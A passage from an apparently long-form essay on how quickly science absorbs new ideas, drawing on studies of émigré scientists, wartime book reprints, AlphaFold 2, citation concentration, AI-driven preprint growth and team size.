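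One reason is that the number of jobs hardly changed. Departments that granted doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. Young mathematicians in Soviet-style fields became much more likely to stop publishing. Borjas and Doran also point out that a scientist can absorb only a limited amount of work, so when better papers arrive, reasonably good ones go unread. They compared countries that took in many émigrés with those that took in few, and concluded that competition for jobs and competition for journal space both mattered.

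Borjas and Doran also estimated the effect on total output, which most such studies do not. From careers before 1992, they predicted that American mathematicians would publish 9,482 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. The Americans and the émigrés together published 9,245 a year, and the difference is not statistically significant. A second estimate, through 2008, shows a gain of just under 4%, which is also not significant.

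The main weakness of these totals is that they leave out everyone who had not published before 1990, including the émigrés' own students. Those students published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than comparable students. Borjas and Doran calculate that worse results among the students of affected American advisers outweighed this gain, but students don't choose their advisers at random.

Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, used the same event to study how mathematicians worked. After 1990, research teams grew more in subfields where the Soviets had been strong than in those where they had been weak, which the economists attribute to the amount that people now had to know. Mathematicians in the subfields where the Soviets had been strong also cited more Soviet work and became more specialised, according to the working-paper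 version. Teams grew both in the United States and elsewhere, so the cause was probably the ideas themselves and not just the arrival of émigrés.

Larger teams don't necessarily discover more, so this result is limited evidence about speed. But larger teams may help explain why total output stayed flat. If each paper needs more people and the number of research jobs is fixed, researchers can learn a great deal without publishing more papers.

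### Chemists who fled Nazi Germany

After the Nazis dismissed Jewish scientists in 1933, many chemists moved to the United States. *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared patents by American inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Patenting in those fields stayed high into the 1950s, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

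The émigrés may have gone to America because their fields were already growing quickly there. To account for this possibility, Moser and colleagues used the fields of the chemists whom the Nazis had dismissed, since the dismissals did not depend on what American inventors would do next. They again found a substantial increase in patenting. A Cato Institute brief on the study explains that they chose chemistry because chemists patent much of what they invent, whereas émigré physicists often did secret work and rarely patented it.

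The increase came from new researchers who entered the émigrés' fields. Inventors already working there did not become more productive. The study's main weakness as evidence about total output is that some of the newcomers might otherwise have patented just as much in another field.

Established researchers gained little from the newcomers in either migration. The difference was that American chemistry had room for more people, while mathematics had a nearly fixed number of posts. If new ideas help a field mainly by attracting recruits, their full effect takes as long as training those recruits.

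### Books and journals without their authors

AI results usually reach scientists as text, so events that changed only what scientists could read are closer parallels in one respect. The First World War is an imperfect example. From 1914 to 1926, the war and then a boycott separated Allied scientists from those in Germany and the other Central countries. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home.

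After 1914, scientists cited recent work from abroad less often, and the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike. Scientists who had depended on foreign research became less productive and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents. Iaria and colleagues found that the loss was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. Access to a few excellent results therefore seems to matter much more than access to many good ones. According to a summary of the study, scientists also produced less research that earned Nobel nominations.

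However, the boycott also kept scientists from meeting, so the study cannot separate the effect of reading from the effect of meeting. Losing results that people already depend on may also hurt more than gaining the same number of new results would help.

The United States unintentionally created a cleaner test during the Second World War. In 1942 the government seized German-owned copyrights and let American publishers reprint German science books under six-month licences, according to the Cato Institute. The American Economic Association reports that the books' average price fell by 25%. In *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, Biasi and Moser (2021) studied work that built on these books. They tracked English-language citations to 283 chemistry and mathematics books from 1920 to 1970, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math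 and Science* (2018).

Biasi and Moser compared English-language citations to each book with citations to the same book in other languages, and compared the reprinted books with Swiss ones. Both comparisons showed that cheaper access led to more follow-on research. Citations rose most in places whose libraries had acquired the books, including less affluent institutions, and they found similar results for patents and new PhDs that used knowledge from the books. However, a chemist who cited a cheap German book might otherwise have found another way to do equally useful work. The rise in citations therefore shows that people used the books, but not how much faster chemistry advanced as a result.

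Scientists did not always read translated research. American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but Borjas and Doran give an example of how little attention some of them got. In January 1962, NASA announced that a satellite had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and English translations of the Soviet reports were already available.

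After the Soviet Union opened up, American mathematicians cited older Soviet papers about 40% more than the previous trend would predict. Americans could now talk to people who knew this work. Part of the increase may have come from easier access to the texts, because Soviet scientists put some of their best work in books that nobody had translated.

### Two hundred million protein structures

In July 2021 Google DeepMind released its AlphaFold 2 program, along with about 365,000 predicted protein structures. A year later its free database covered more than 200 million proteins. In the previous 50 years biologists had worked out about 130,000 distinct structures by experiment. Determining one structure this way could take years and cost $100,000 or more.

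Biologists took up AlphaFold 2's predictions quickly. In *AI in Science: Emerging Evidence from AlphaFold 2*, David Ampudia Vicente and George Richardson (2025) of the Innovation Growth Lab estimate that 218,000 articles used some element of the program in their methods. This is a better guide to uptake than their count of almost two million connected researchers, which includes people whose papers only cite other papers that cite AlphaFold 2. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that 20.5% of the new experimental structures deposited in 2024 came with papers citing AlphaFold 2. Uptake followed an S-shaped curve, and data from the first 18 months were enough to predict that it would level off.

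Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, show why AlphaFold spread so fast. Biologists who study proteins with X-rays usually interpret their measurements by starting from the known structure of a similar protein. For unfamiliar proteins, they often had no such structure. By early 2024, when these biologists reported their starting structure for a protein with no close known relative, it came from AlphaFold more than half the time. They needed little new training to use AlphaFold's predictions because the predictions fitted into a step they already performed, much as doctors needed little new training to prescribe tetracycline.

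### Did AlphaFold lead to more experiments?

Hill and Stein found that after AlphaFold's release, biologists deposited almost the same number of experimental structures each quarter through early 2024, and leading journals kept publishing them at a similar rate. AlphaFold's predictions might have reduced that number by replacing experiments, or greatly increased it by making experiments easier.

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, seem to disagree. They compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold could predict with confidence. Experimental deposits rose 41% for fully covered proteins relative to those with no usable prediction, and follow-up work on proteins that biologists had already studied rose 64%. Few proteins have no usable prediction, so it is fairer to compare the best-covered quarter with the worst-covered quarter. The increases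 are then 14% for deposits and 21% for follow-up work. The effects kept growing through 2025.

These results could hold even if biologists did no more experiments in total. Mohnen and Gans's method removes any change that affected all proteins alike, so it shows where biologists directed their experiments but not whether they did more of them. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, of the Innovation Growth Lab, report that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45% to 49% more structures but published only 2.5% more papers. This doesn't imply a larger total either, because structural biologists who were already productive were more likely to adopt the program, according to another study that Hill and Stein cite. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson adjusted for earlier differences between scientists, but they could not observe everything that made someone an early user. The lab discloses that Google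 DeepMind supported the work, although the lab kept control of the methods and the report.

The evidence conflicts on whether AlphaFold led biologists to experiment on new kinds of protein. Sun and colleagues found that the share of such work had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than the old trend implied, and the change was concentrated among proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicted well. Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures for well-predicted proteins, and the first structures biologists produced were mostly of proteins similar to known ones.

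Neither result is secure. Sun and colleagues show that papers citing AlphaFold account for most of the change, but biologists who study unfamiliar proteins need AlphaFold most, so they would probably cite it even if it hadn't influenced their choice of protein. Mohnen and Gans concede that first structures of well-predicted proteins were already becoming rarer before AlphaFold's release.

### Did later discoveries increase?

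The evidence is clearer for biologists who use structures to study something else. Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, knew that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold helped the team work out that three sperm proteins, including one that nobody had linked to reproduction, might join together to make this recognition possible. Experiments supported the idea, and the team published it in 2024.

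To measure such effects more widely, Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one and so gained little from a prediction. Research on the proteins without structures rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others over the years after the release, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. Sun and colleagues found a similar shift in a separate set of papers. Research on the two groups might have diverged even without AlphaFold, because biologists had already studied the more important proteins, but the groups followed similar trends until 2021.

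These figures are also relative, but they allow a rough estimate of the total. Only 8% of the proteins had an experimental structure, but they averaged 9 to 18 times as many papers each as the rest, so each group accounted for roughly half of the research. If AlphaFold didn't affect the amount of work on proteins with experimental structures, total research rose by about 10% over the period, and by at most about 20% in 2024. If biologists only moved from one group to the other, total research didn't rise.

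Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug research on the newly modelled proteins in the first three years, but their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their experiments private. A delay is plausible, though, because a structure alone doesn't tell drug researchers whether a protein causes a disease. Biologists have to establish that first, and Hill and Stein's data suggest that this work has begun.

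### People, text and predictions compared

| Event | When a change appeared | Total output | Main difference from AI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet mathematics opens | Within about two years | No clear change | Émigrés competed for a fixed number of posts |
| German chemists emigrate | After 1933, lasting into the 1950s | Unknown | Émigrés drew newcomers into their fields |
| First World War and boycott | During the break of 1914–1926 | Probably fell | Scientists lost work they already relied on |
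| Wartime reprints | After 1942 | Unknown | Human authors wrote the books for human readers |
| AlphaFold 2 | Use within months, more research on new proteins within about three years | Experiments flat, later research up by perhaps 10% | Predictions came in a form biologists already used |

The sizes of these effects don't show whether people spread ideas better than text, because a 31% increase in patents can't be compared directly with a rise in book citations. The Soviet case is the best direct evidence, since Americans paid more attention to old papers once they could meet the people who knew that work. AlphaFold spread without such contact, but biologists had to learn much less to use it than physicists did to use Feynman diagrams.

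An AI system that can answer questions has some of the advantages of both an émigré and a reprint. It can explain a difficult step on request, as Reshetikhin could for Diaconis, and it can do so for thousands of people at once without taking anyone's post. That removes one of the two pressures that Borjas and Doran identified, but not the other, since AI results still compete with human ones for readers and journal space. Access to the system may also matter less than access to books did. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) found that AlphaFold helped researchers at lower-ranked universities publish a larger share of the papers in top journals, much as cheap reprints had helped poorer institutions. But another study that Hill and Stein cite found that AlphaFold widened the citation gap between more and less cited researchers.

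None of these events made a whole field advance several times faster. The migrations are weak evidence against a large speed-up from AI because they were small. The Soviet émigrés added about 1% to the number of working American mathematicians. AlphaFold is stronger evidence because it multiplied the number of available protein structures by more than 1,000, although most of those proteins interest few biologists. Three years later, research that uses structures had grown by perhaps a tenth, as Benjamin Jones's model would predict if finding structures was only a small part of the work.

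## How much new work can a field take in?

Borjas and Doran point out that scientists can absorb only so much work. How much a field can take in therefore depends largely on how much time its members have to read.

Suppose a field has 10,000 scientists, each of whom reads 100 papers a year carefully. If they publish 20,000 papers a year, each paper gets 50 careful readers on average, and each scientist reads one paper in 200. If the field doubles in size and output, each paper still gets 50 readers, but each scientist now reads only one in 400. If AI instead lets the original 10,000 scientists publish 40,000 papers, each scientist again reads one in 400, and each paper gets only 25 readers. Most of the historical evidence comes from fields that grew by adding people, so it may understate the problem when AI increases output without adding scientists.

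### Attention in large fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014. For each of the 241 subjects in the Web of Science database, they compared years with few published papers to years with many.

Citations became more concentrated as fields grew. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%, and the share going to the least-cited half had fallen from 43.7% to just over 20%. The set of most-cited papers also changed less. In the largest fields, these papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer each year.

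Chu and Evans offer two explanations. One is the overload that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, which also pushes authors to tie their papers to famous ones. The other is that new ideas interfere with each other, which Chu and Evans compare to dropping sand on a pile. If the grains fall one at a time, one can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, many small slides collide and none gets far.

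Some of their evidence fits the second explanation well. Among papers from 1980 that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1%, the typical paper took nine years to get there in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a field with 100,000. In a large field, papers rarely became famous unless they did so almost immediately. Experienced scientists also cited famous papers more as their field grew, so the pattern doesn't come only from how newcomers were trained.

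Large fields also had a smaller share of disruptive papers, which later authors cite instead of older work. The last row of the table shows the share of highly disruptive papers multiplied by the number of papers.

| Papers in the field per year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share more disruptive than not | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share in the most disruptive 5% of all papers | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
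| Number in the most disruptive 5% | 88 | 360 | 600 |

Chu and Evans emphasise the falling shares, but the number of highly disruptive papers still rises as a field grows. A field with 100 times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which points to steeply diminishing returns rather than a standstill. This sevenfold rise is also much smaller than the 32-fold gain that MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula gives for 100 times the research effort, though papers and effort are different measures.

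### Why citations are a poor measure of progress

Chu and Evans show that citations are concentrated in large fields, but not that size is the cause. In a supplement, they discuss another explanation, that a young field may try many directions until it settles on a fruitful set of ideas, and then grow because those ideas are fruitful. Size still mattered after they allowed for the passage of time, but they could not rule this explanation out. Some of the stability at the top may also be arithmetic. The citation gaps between leading papers are much wider in a large field, so a few extra citations are less likely to reorder them than in a small field.

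A field can also progress rapidly while its citations are concentrated on a few papers. A 1976 article describing a way to measure small quantities of protein has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, because biologists use the method. Yet as Chu and Evans acknowledge, nobody would say that molecular biology has stood still.

A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), calls its argument very plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily test on its own. CRISPR and deep learning, for example, spread quickly through very large fields. New theories spread less easily, which fits the contrast between tetracycline and Feynman diagrams.

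One capable team is enough to take the next step in a chain of results, so crowding does the most damage when nobody knows which team that is, particularly if it works in another field.

### How far new concepts travel

Ideas now seem to reach other fields less often. Berkes and Gaetani (2026), in *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, followed about 42,000 concepts through PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They counted a term as a new concept if it appeared in a standard medical thesaurus but not in the abstract of any earlier paper. One such term, "immunodeficiency virus", first appeared in 1986, and more than 15,000 papers used it within ten years.

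For each concept introduced between 1980 and 2009, Berkes and Gaetani compared the papers that used it in its first year with those that took it up within ten years. They used software to turn each abstract into a point in a mathematical space where texts with similar meanings are close together. They then measured how broadly each concept spread by taking the median distance between its earliest papers and the later ones.

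Berkes and Gaetani illustrate the scale with a 1996 paper on how fruit flies fight infection. Another paper on fruit-fly immunity lies 0.33 away from it, a paper on immunity in mammals 0.58, and a paper from an unrelated area 0.74. Concepts from 2009 spread about 0.06 less far than concepts from 1980. That is roughly half a standard deviation (a measure of how much concepts typically differ), and about a quarter of the difference between the fruit-fly paper's distance and the mammal paper's. The comparison is between concepts with similar numbers of users, so the later concepts spread less far because their users worked closer to where the concept began, not simply because they had fewer users.

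Distances would also have shrunk if all biomedical papers had become more alike. To check for this, Berkes and Gaetani ran a placebo test 12 times, replacing the papers that used each concept with random papers from the same years and subject areas. The distances to the random papers rose slightly over the period, so growing similarity among papers in general cannot explain the narrowing.

### Bridging and dilution

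Berkes and Gaetani think specialised language is part of the reason. In their model, how well people in another field understand an idea depends on three things:

comprehension = *ζ* − *λ* × *k*^*ψ* × *i*/*a*^*φ* − *η* × *k* × *a*

Here *i* is the distance between the reader's field and the author's, from 0 to 1. The variable *k* is the idea's depth, or how far it is from basic principles, and *a* is how accessible the author's language is. The Greek letters are positive constants. People adopt an idea if they understand it well enough for their own purposes, so comprehension also equals the share of a field that adopts it.

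Accessible language reduces the middle term, the penalty for distance, an effect Berkes and Gaetani call bridging. But it also increases the last term, an effect they call dilution, because simpler wording loses precision that every reader needs.

Suppose the share of a field that understands an idea, and so adopts it, is 1 − 0.6*i*/*a* − 0.1*a*, where *i* is the field's distance from the author's own (from 0 to 1) and *a* is how plainly the author writes. If the author writes technically (*a* = 1), 90% of the author's own field adopts the idea, but only 30% of the most distant field does. If the author writes more plainly (*a* = 2), the figures are 80% and 50%, and average adoption across all fields rises from 60% to 65%. An author who cares mainly about close colleagues will still write technically, and universities and funders mostly reward scientists for impressing close colleagues.

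Deeper ideas increase both dilution and bridging. If dilution grows faster, scientists will write more technically as knowledge accumulates, and their ideas will reach fewer fields. The data fit this account. Between 1980 and 2009, the share of common words in abstracts that introduced new concepts fell by about four percentage points. The scientists who introduced these concepts also became more specialised, which Berkes and Gaetani take as a sign that the ideas were deeper, since people have to learn more to reach the frontier.

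### What plainer writing might change

Concepts introduced in plainer language spread further. A one-standard-deviation increase in the use of common words was associated with a 0.19-standard-deviation increase in how broadly a concept spread, or about 0.12 when comparing concepts from the same subject and year. This may be partly because general ideas are both easier to describe and more widely useful, so Berkes and Gaetani also compared how different fields adopted the same concept. A field was more likely to adopt a concept if its researchers already used more of the words in the concept's original abstracts. A one-standard-deviation increase in this familiarity raised the chance of adoption by over five percentage points.

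This comparison removes differences in the quality of concepts, but it can't fully separate the effect of shared vocabulary from that of shared interests, because fields that use the same words often study the same problems.

The estimated effect of language is also too small to explain most of the narrowing. By this estimate, the four-point fall in common words accounts for between a tenth and a fifth of it. Greater specialisation adds a few per cent. Both may contribute more, since word counts and publication records are crude measures of accessibility and depth, but much of the narrowing probably has other causes.

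Berkes and Gaetani also had ChatGPT rewrite the abstract of the fruit-fly paper in more accessible language. Common words rose from 77.9% of the text to 92.7%. If the link between wording and spread is causal, a change that large would undo roughly 40% to 70% of the narrowing since 1980. They did not test whether scientists in other fields understood or used the new version, but they cite a study by Mumtaz (2025), which found that companies used academic research more when someone had translated the findings into plainer language.

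The rewriting also shows a weakness in the measure, which depends on wording as well as ideas. The new abstract was 0.2 away from the original, about three times the total decline since 1980, although the idea was the same. If each specialty has developed more jargon of its own, its papers may look closer together even if ideas travel as far as before. The placebo test would not detect this, because its random papers come from much broader subject areas.

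### The rising load

While these barriers were growing, AI made papers much easier to produce. arXiv, the largest server where scientists post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, 2026). Monthly submissions took eight years to double, then doubled again in two. *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (Xataka, 2026) puts the number of volunteer moderators at 150 to 300, or about 135 to 270 papers per moderator that month.

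On 1 October arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month. It still received a record 42,152 submissions that month (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). A jointly written paper counts only against the person who uploads it (The Insider, 2026), so co-authors can take turns uploading. The limit also doesn't restrict growth that comes from many people submitting one or two papers each.

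Growth varies a lot by field. The Insider reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold in two years. In theoretical high-energy physics, submissions in early 2026 were about 13% higher than a year before, counted by original date. Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, at first seemed to find that they had nearly doubled, because he had counted papers by the date of their latest revision.

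Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million papers on three preprint servers from January 2018 to June 2024, using the wording of abstracts to detect AI use. After scientists first used AI, their output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the server, relative to similar scientists who had not used it. The increase was as high as 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably gained most from help with English. These estimates may be too high, because scientists who are already writing more papers give the detector more chances to find AI use.

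AI also made the quality of papers harder to judge. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to get into a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Readers can no longer take sophisticated writing as a sign of careful work, and Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations. That would make it harder for good ideas from little-known scientists to get noticed.

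### More papers on fewer topics

Scientists who use AI as a research method, for example to analyse data, also publish more. Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. Researchers who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

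Papers that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics than other papers, apparently because AI works best where data are plentiful. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Some that cited the same AI paper dealt with nearly identical subjects, so researchers may have been duplicating each other's work without knowing it.

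We can't yet infer much about science as a whole from this narrowing, because only 0.75% of the papers used AI. Most of the data predate language models, and ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. A finding about team size could matter more for how much new work a field can take in. Teams that used AI had two junior scientists on average, compared with nearly three in other teams. If AI lets fewer people write each paper, there are fewer potential readers per paper.

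### Who reviews the papers?

Peer reviewers have to read closely, so a shortage of attention affects them early. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). It had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025, about one per paper, so if every paper needs four reviews, each reviewer has to write about four. It also had 1,985 area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, or about one for every 11 papers.

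A conference that recruits reviewers from among its authors can keep up with growing submissions as long as the growth comes from new authors. If the same authors use AI to submit twice as many papers, each of them has to review twice as many.

Scientists have little reason to read other people's papers, since they build careers on their own and get little credit for reading. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* describes a trial of a stronger incentive, announced for 2026. Area chairs who had submitted papers would not see the reviews of those papers until they had finished their assigned work, or until shortly before the deadline for replying to reviewers.

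### AI as a reading aid

AI could also increase a field's capacity by helping people find, understand and check papers. Kusumegi and colleagues measured its effect on how people find papers, using records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv. In February 2023 Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The researchers compared the papers people reached through Bing with those they reached through Google, before and after the change.

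After the chatbot arrived, Bing users opened books 26% more often relative to Google users, and opened slightly newer and less-cited papers. Scientists' citations shifted the same way once they began writing with AI. They became 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were four or five months newer on average and had about 2% less citation impact.

This is the opposite of what Chu and Evans found in growing fields, where attention moved towards famous papers. The result is encouraging, but the change in citations is small. People who switched to Bing for its chatbot may already have had broader interests. The study measured which papers people opened and cited, so it doesn't show whether they read more papers or understood them better.

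Some scientists already depend on AI to choose what to read. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says nobody can look through each day's new papers without AI tools to pick out the valuable ones, according to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* (2026). But AI can also add to the load by generating review articles, which are supposed to save people from reading everything else. The Decoder reports that arXiv received so many review articles in computer science, many of them AI-generated, that it now requires a journal or conference to have accepted them first.

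A summary that a reader requests does not add to what others have to read. It could also avoid the trade-off between bridging and dilution, because authors could write precisely for specialists while AI explained the paper to each outsider in familiar terms. The trade-off exists in Berkes and Gaetani's model only because an author has to choose one level of language for all readers.

Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could flag inconsistent methods and check claims, but are unsure whether this would help editors or create new problems. Good screening would save people from reading bad papers, but they would still need time to absorb the good ones.

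In the available measurements, AI has helped scientists write papers more than it has helped them read papers. By mid-2024, scientists who wrote with AI were posting at least a third more papers, while the measured benefit to readers was a modest change in what they found. Today's systems explain papers much better than those of 2024, but arXiv's monthly submissions have also doubled since then. If the number of scientists stayed the same, each would have to read twice as many papers carefully to give every paper as many readers as before. But if only a quarter of the additional papers deserve careful reading and AI can reliably identify them, each scientist would need to read only 25% more.

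## Do more collaborators and closer contact speed up discovery?

Scientists can also cope with a growing literature by dividing it among specialists, so that no one person has to learn everything a project needs. Teams have grown in nearly every field. Between 1955 and 2000 the average science or engineering paper went from 1.9 authors to 3.5. Even in mathematics, where few people need shared equipment, the average rose from 1.22 to 1.84.

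### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that teams grow because knowledge accumulates. Each generation must either study longer to reach the frontier or learn a smaller part of the field. In his model, the amount an inventor has to learn equals the share of the field they master multiplied by how much there is to know. If the amount to know doubles and people study no more than before, each masters half as large a share, so a project that draws on the whole field needs at least twice as many people.

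The microprocessor is one of his examples. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how.

US patents from 1975 to 1999 fit the theory. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the average age at first patent rose by about eight months per decade. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to switch fields between patents. Across fields, average team size ranged from 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs, but inventors in almost every field first patented at about 29. People in fields with more to learn apparently specialised more and worked in larger teams, rather than studying for longer.

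Cheaper communication could also have made teams larger, but it wouldn't explain why inventors started later. If Jones is right, teamwork keeps science advancing but doesn't speed it up, because each discovery takes more people than it used to. This would help explain why a huge increase in research effort hasn't raised economic growth.

### The cost of coordination

Team members also have to keep each other informed. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five people and 190 for twenty. Suppose each pair needs to talk for half an hour a week and each person works 40 hours.

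| Team size | Pairs | Hours left for research, per person | Hours left for research, whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 38 | 190 |
| 20 | 190 | 30.5 | 610 |
| 40 | 780 | 20.5 | 820 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 0.5 | 40 |

Going from five people to twenty gives 3.2 times as much research time, not four. Beyond about 40 people, each new member reduces the total research time. Real teams avoid this by splitting into groups whose leaders talk to each other. This saves time, but two people who each have half of an idea may then never meet.

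### What cheaper contact changed

In the 1980s American universities began joining BITNET, an early network that let academics email each other. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2008) studied papers in seven leading engineering journals and found that joining BITNET led universities to collaborate more. Middle-ranking universities gained most, mainly by working with top-ranking ones. The effect was largest for universities located near each other, which suggests that email worked best alongside in-person meetings.

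BITNET seems to have increased output as well as collaboration. According to *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, inventors with university connections patented substantially more after the network arrived, mostly in newly formed teams. Corporate inventors without such connections did not, so a general rise in patenting probably doesn't explain the increase.

Cheaper travel had a similar effect. When the low-cost airline Southwest opened routes between many American cities from 1993 to 2012, chemists at either end of a new route collaborated about 50% more, according to NBER's *More Affordable Travel Alters Chemistry of Collaborations* (2018). The published version, Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé's *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (2020), puts the increase at 30% to 110%, depending on the method. The chemists' projects also became more novel and drew more on complementary skills.

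These effects on who works with whom are large, but total discovery probably rose by less, because a chemist who gains a distant partner may spend less time with a local one. The gain from spreading ideas faster would also be limited. At the starting rates in the earlier epidemic example, 50% more contact makes an idea spread only 1.3 times as fast.

### Thinking together at a distance

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, by Lin, Frey and Wu, examined 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and found that the average distance between co-authors grew from about 100 km to nearly 1,000 km. It also found that 28% of papers were more disruptive than not when all the co-authors worked in one city, compared with 22% when they were more than 600 km apart. Most of that gap came from differences in the fields, periods, teams and scientists involved, and after adjusting for these the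 figures were 20.4% and 19.5%.

Their evidence on who does what is stronger. Some journals publish a statement of each author's contribution, and the researchers collected these for nearly 90,000 papers. The same scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of their papers with local teams but only 51% of those with remote teams. Distance had less effect on who performed the experiments. In remote teams, junior and senior scientists, as judged by citations, were less likely to develop the idea together than scientists with similar citation counts. The citation gap made no difference in local teams.

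Scientists may choose remote partners for technical help, so distance isn't necessarily the cause. The data also end in 2020, before most scientists had much practice with video calls.

### Do small teams make more breakthroughs?

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) compared more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the most cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one among the most disruptive 5%. Nearly two thirds of the effect of team size remained in comparisons of work by the same scientist. Large teams tended to build on recent, popular work, and small teams on older, less familiar ideas. A version published in *Nature* in 2019 became one of the best-known studies of scientific teams.

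The finding depends on the disruption index:

*D* = (*N*<sub>F</sub> − *N*<sub>B</sub>) / (*N*<sub>F</sub> + *N*<sub>B</sub> + *N*<sub>R</sub>)

Here *N*<sub>F</sub> is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, *N*<sub>B</sub> the number that cite both, and *N*<sub>R</sub> the number that cite only the references. If these are 60, 40 and 100, *D* is 0.1. Suppose the paper had also cited a popular article that 800 other papers cite. *N*<sub>R</sub> would rise to 900 and *D* would fall to 0.02, although the discovery would be the same.

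This matters because larger teams cite more references. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, adjusted for this in 7.8 million articles. They found that team size had very little effect, and that above about eight authors, larger teams scored higher. They also criticise the study of remote teams for not adjusting for the number of references. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted only the first five years of citations. They found that over 20 years or more, small teams again scored higher, perhaps because others take longer to recognise their work.

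The dispute resumed in October 2026 with Huang and Xie's *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors. Larger teams then scored higher on disruption, even when citations were counted over 30 years. Huang and Xie also devised a new index, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. This index also favoured larger teams, and it identified prizewinning papers much better than the old one.

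Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, object that the new index labels almost every important paper disruptive. The old index classed 107 Nobel-winning papers as developing earlier work, and the new one classed 106 of them as disruptive. One of the 106 reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an ultracold state of matter, from sodium atoms soon after another team had made one from rubidium. Papers score this way because a reference lowers a paper's new score only if more than half of the papers citing that paper also cite the reference. An obscure reference has too few citations for that, so a long list of obscure references makes a paper look disruptive.

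That is a serious flaw, but it doesn't show that the original claim is right. Lin, Yang and Wu also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that larger teams were more likely to write papers in the 5% that most strongly developed earlier work. They did not show that larger teams wrote fewer disruptive papers, and a group can produce more papers at both extremes. There is fairly good evidence that large teams often consolidate existing ideas, but only weak evidence that small teams make more breakthroughs. Neither index measures how quickly anyone made a discovery.

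### Why more contact can hurt

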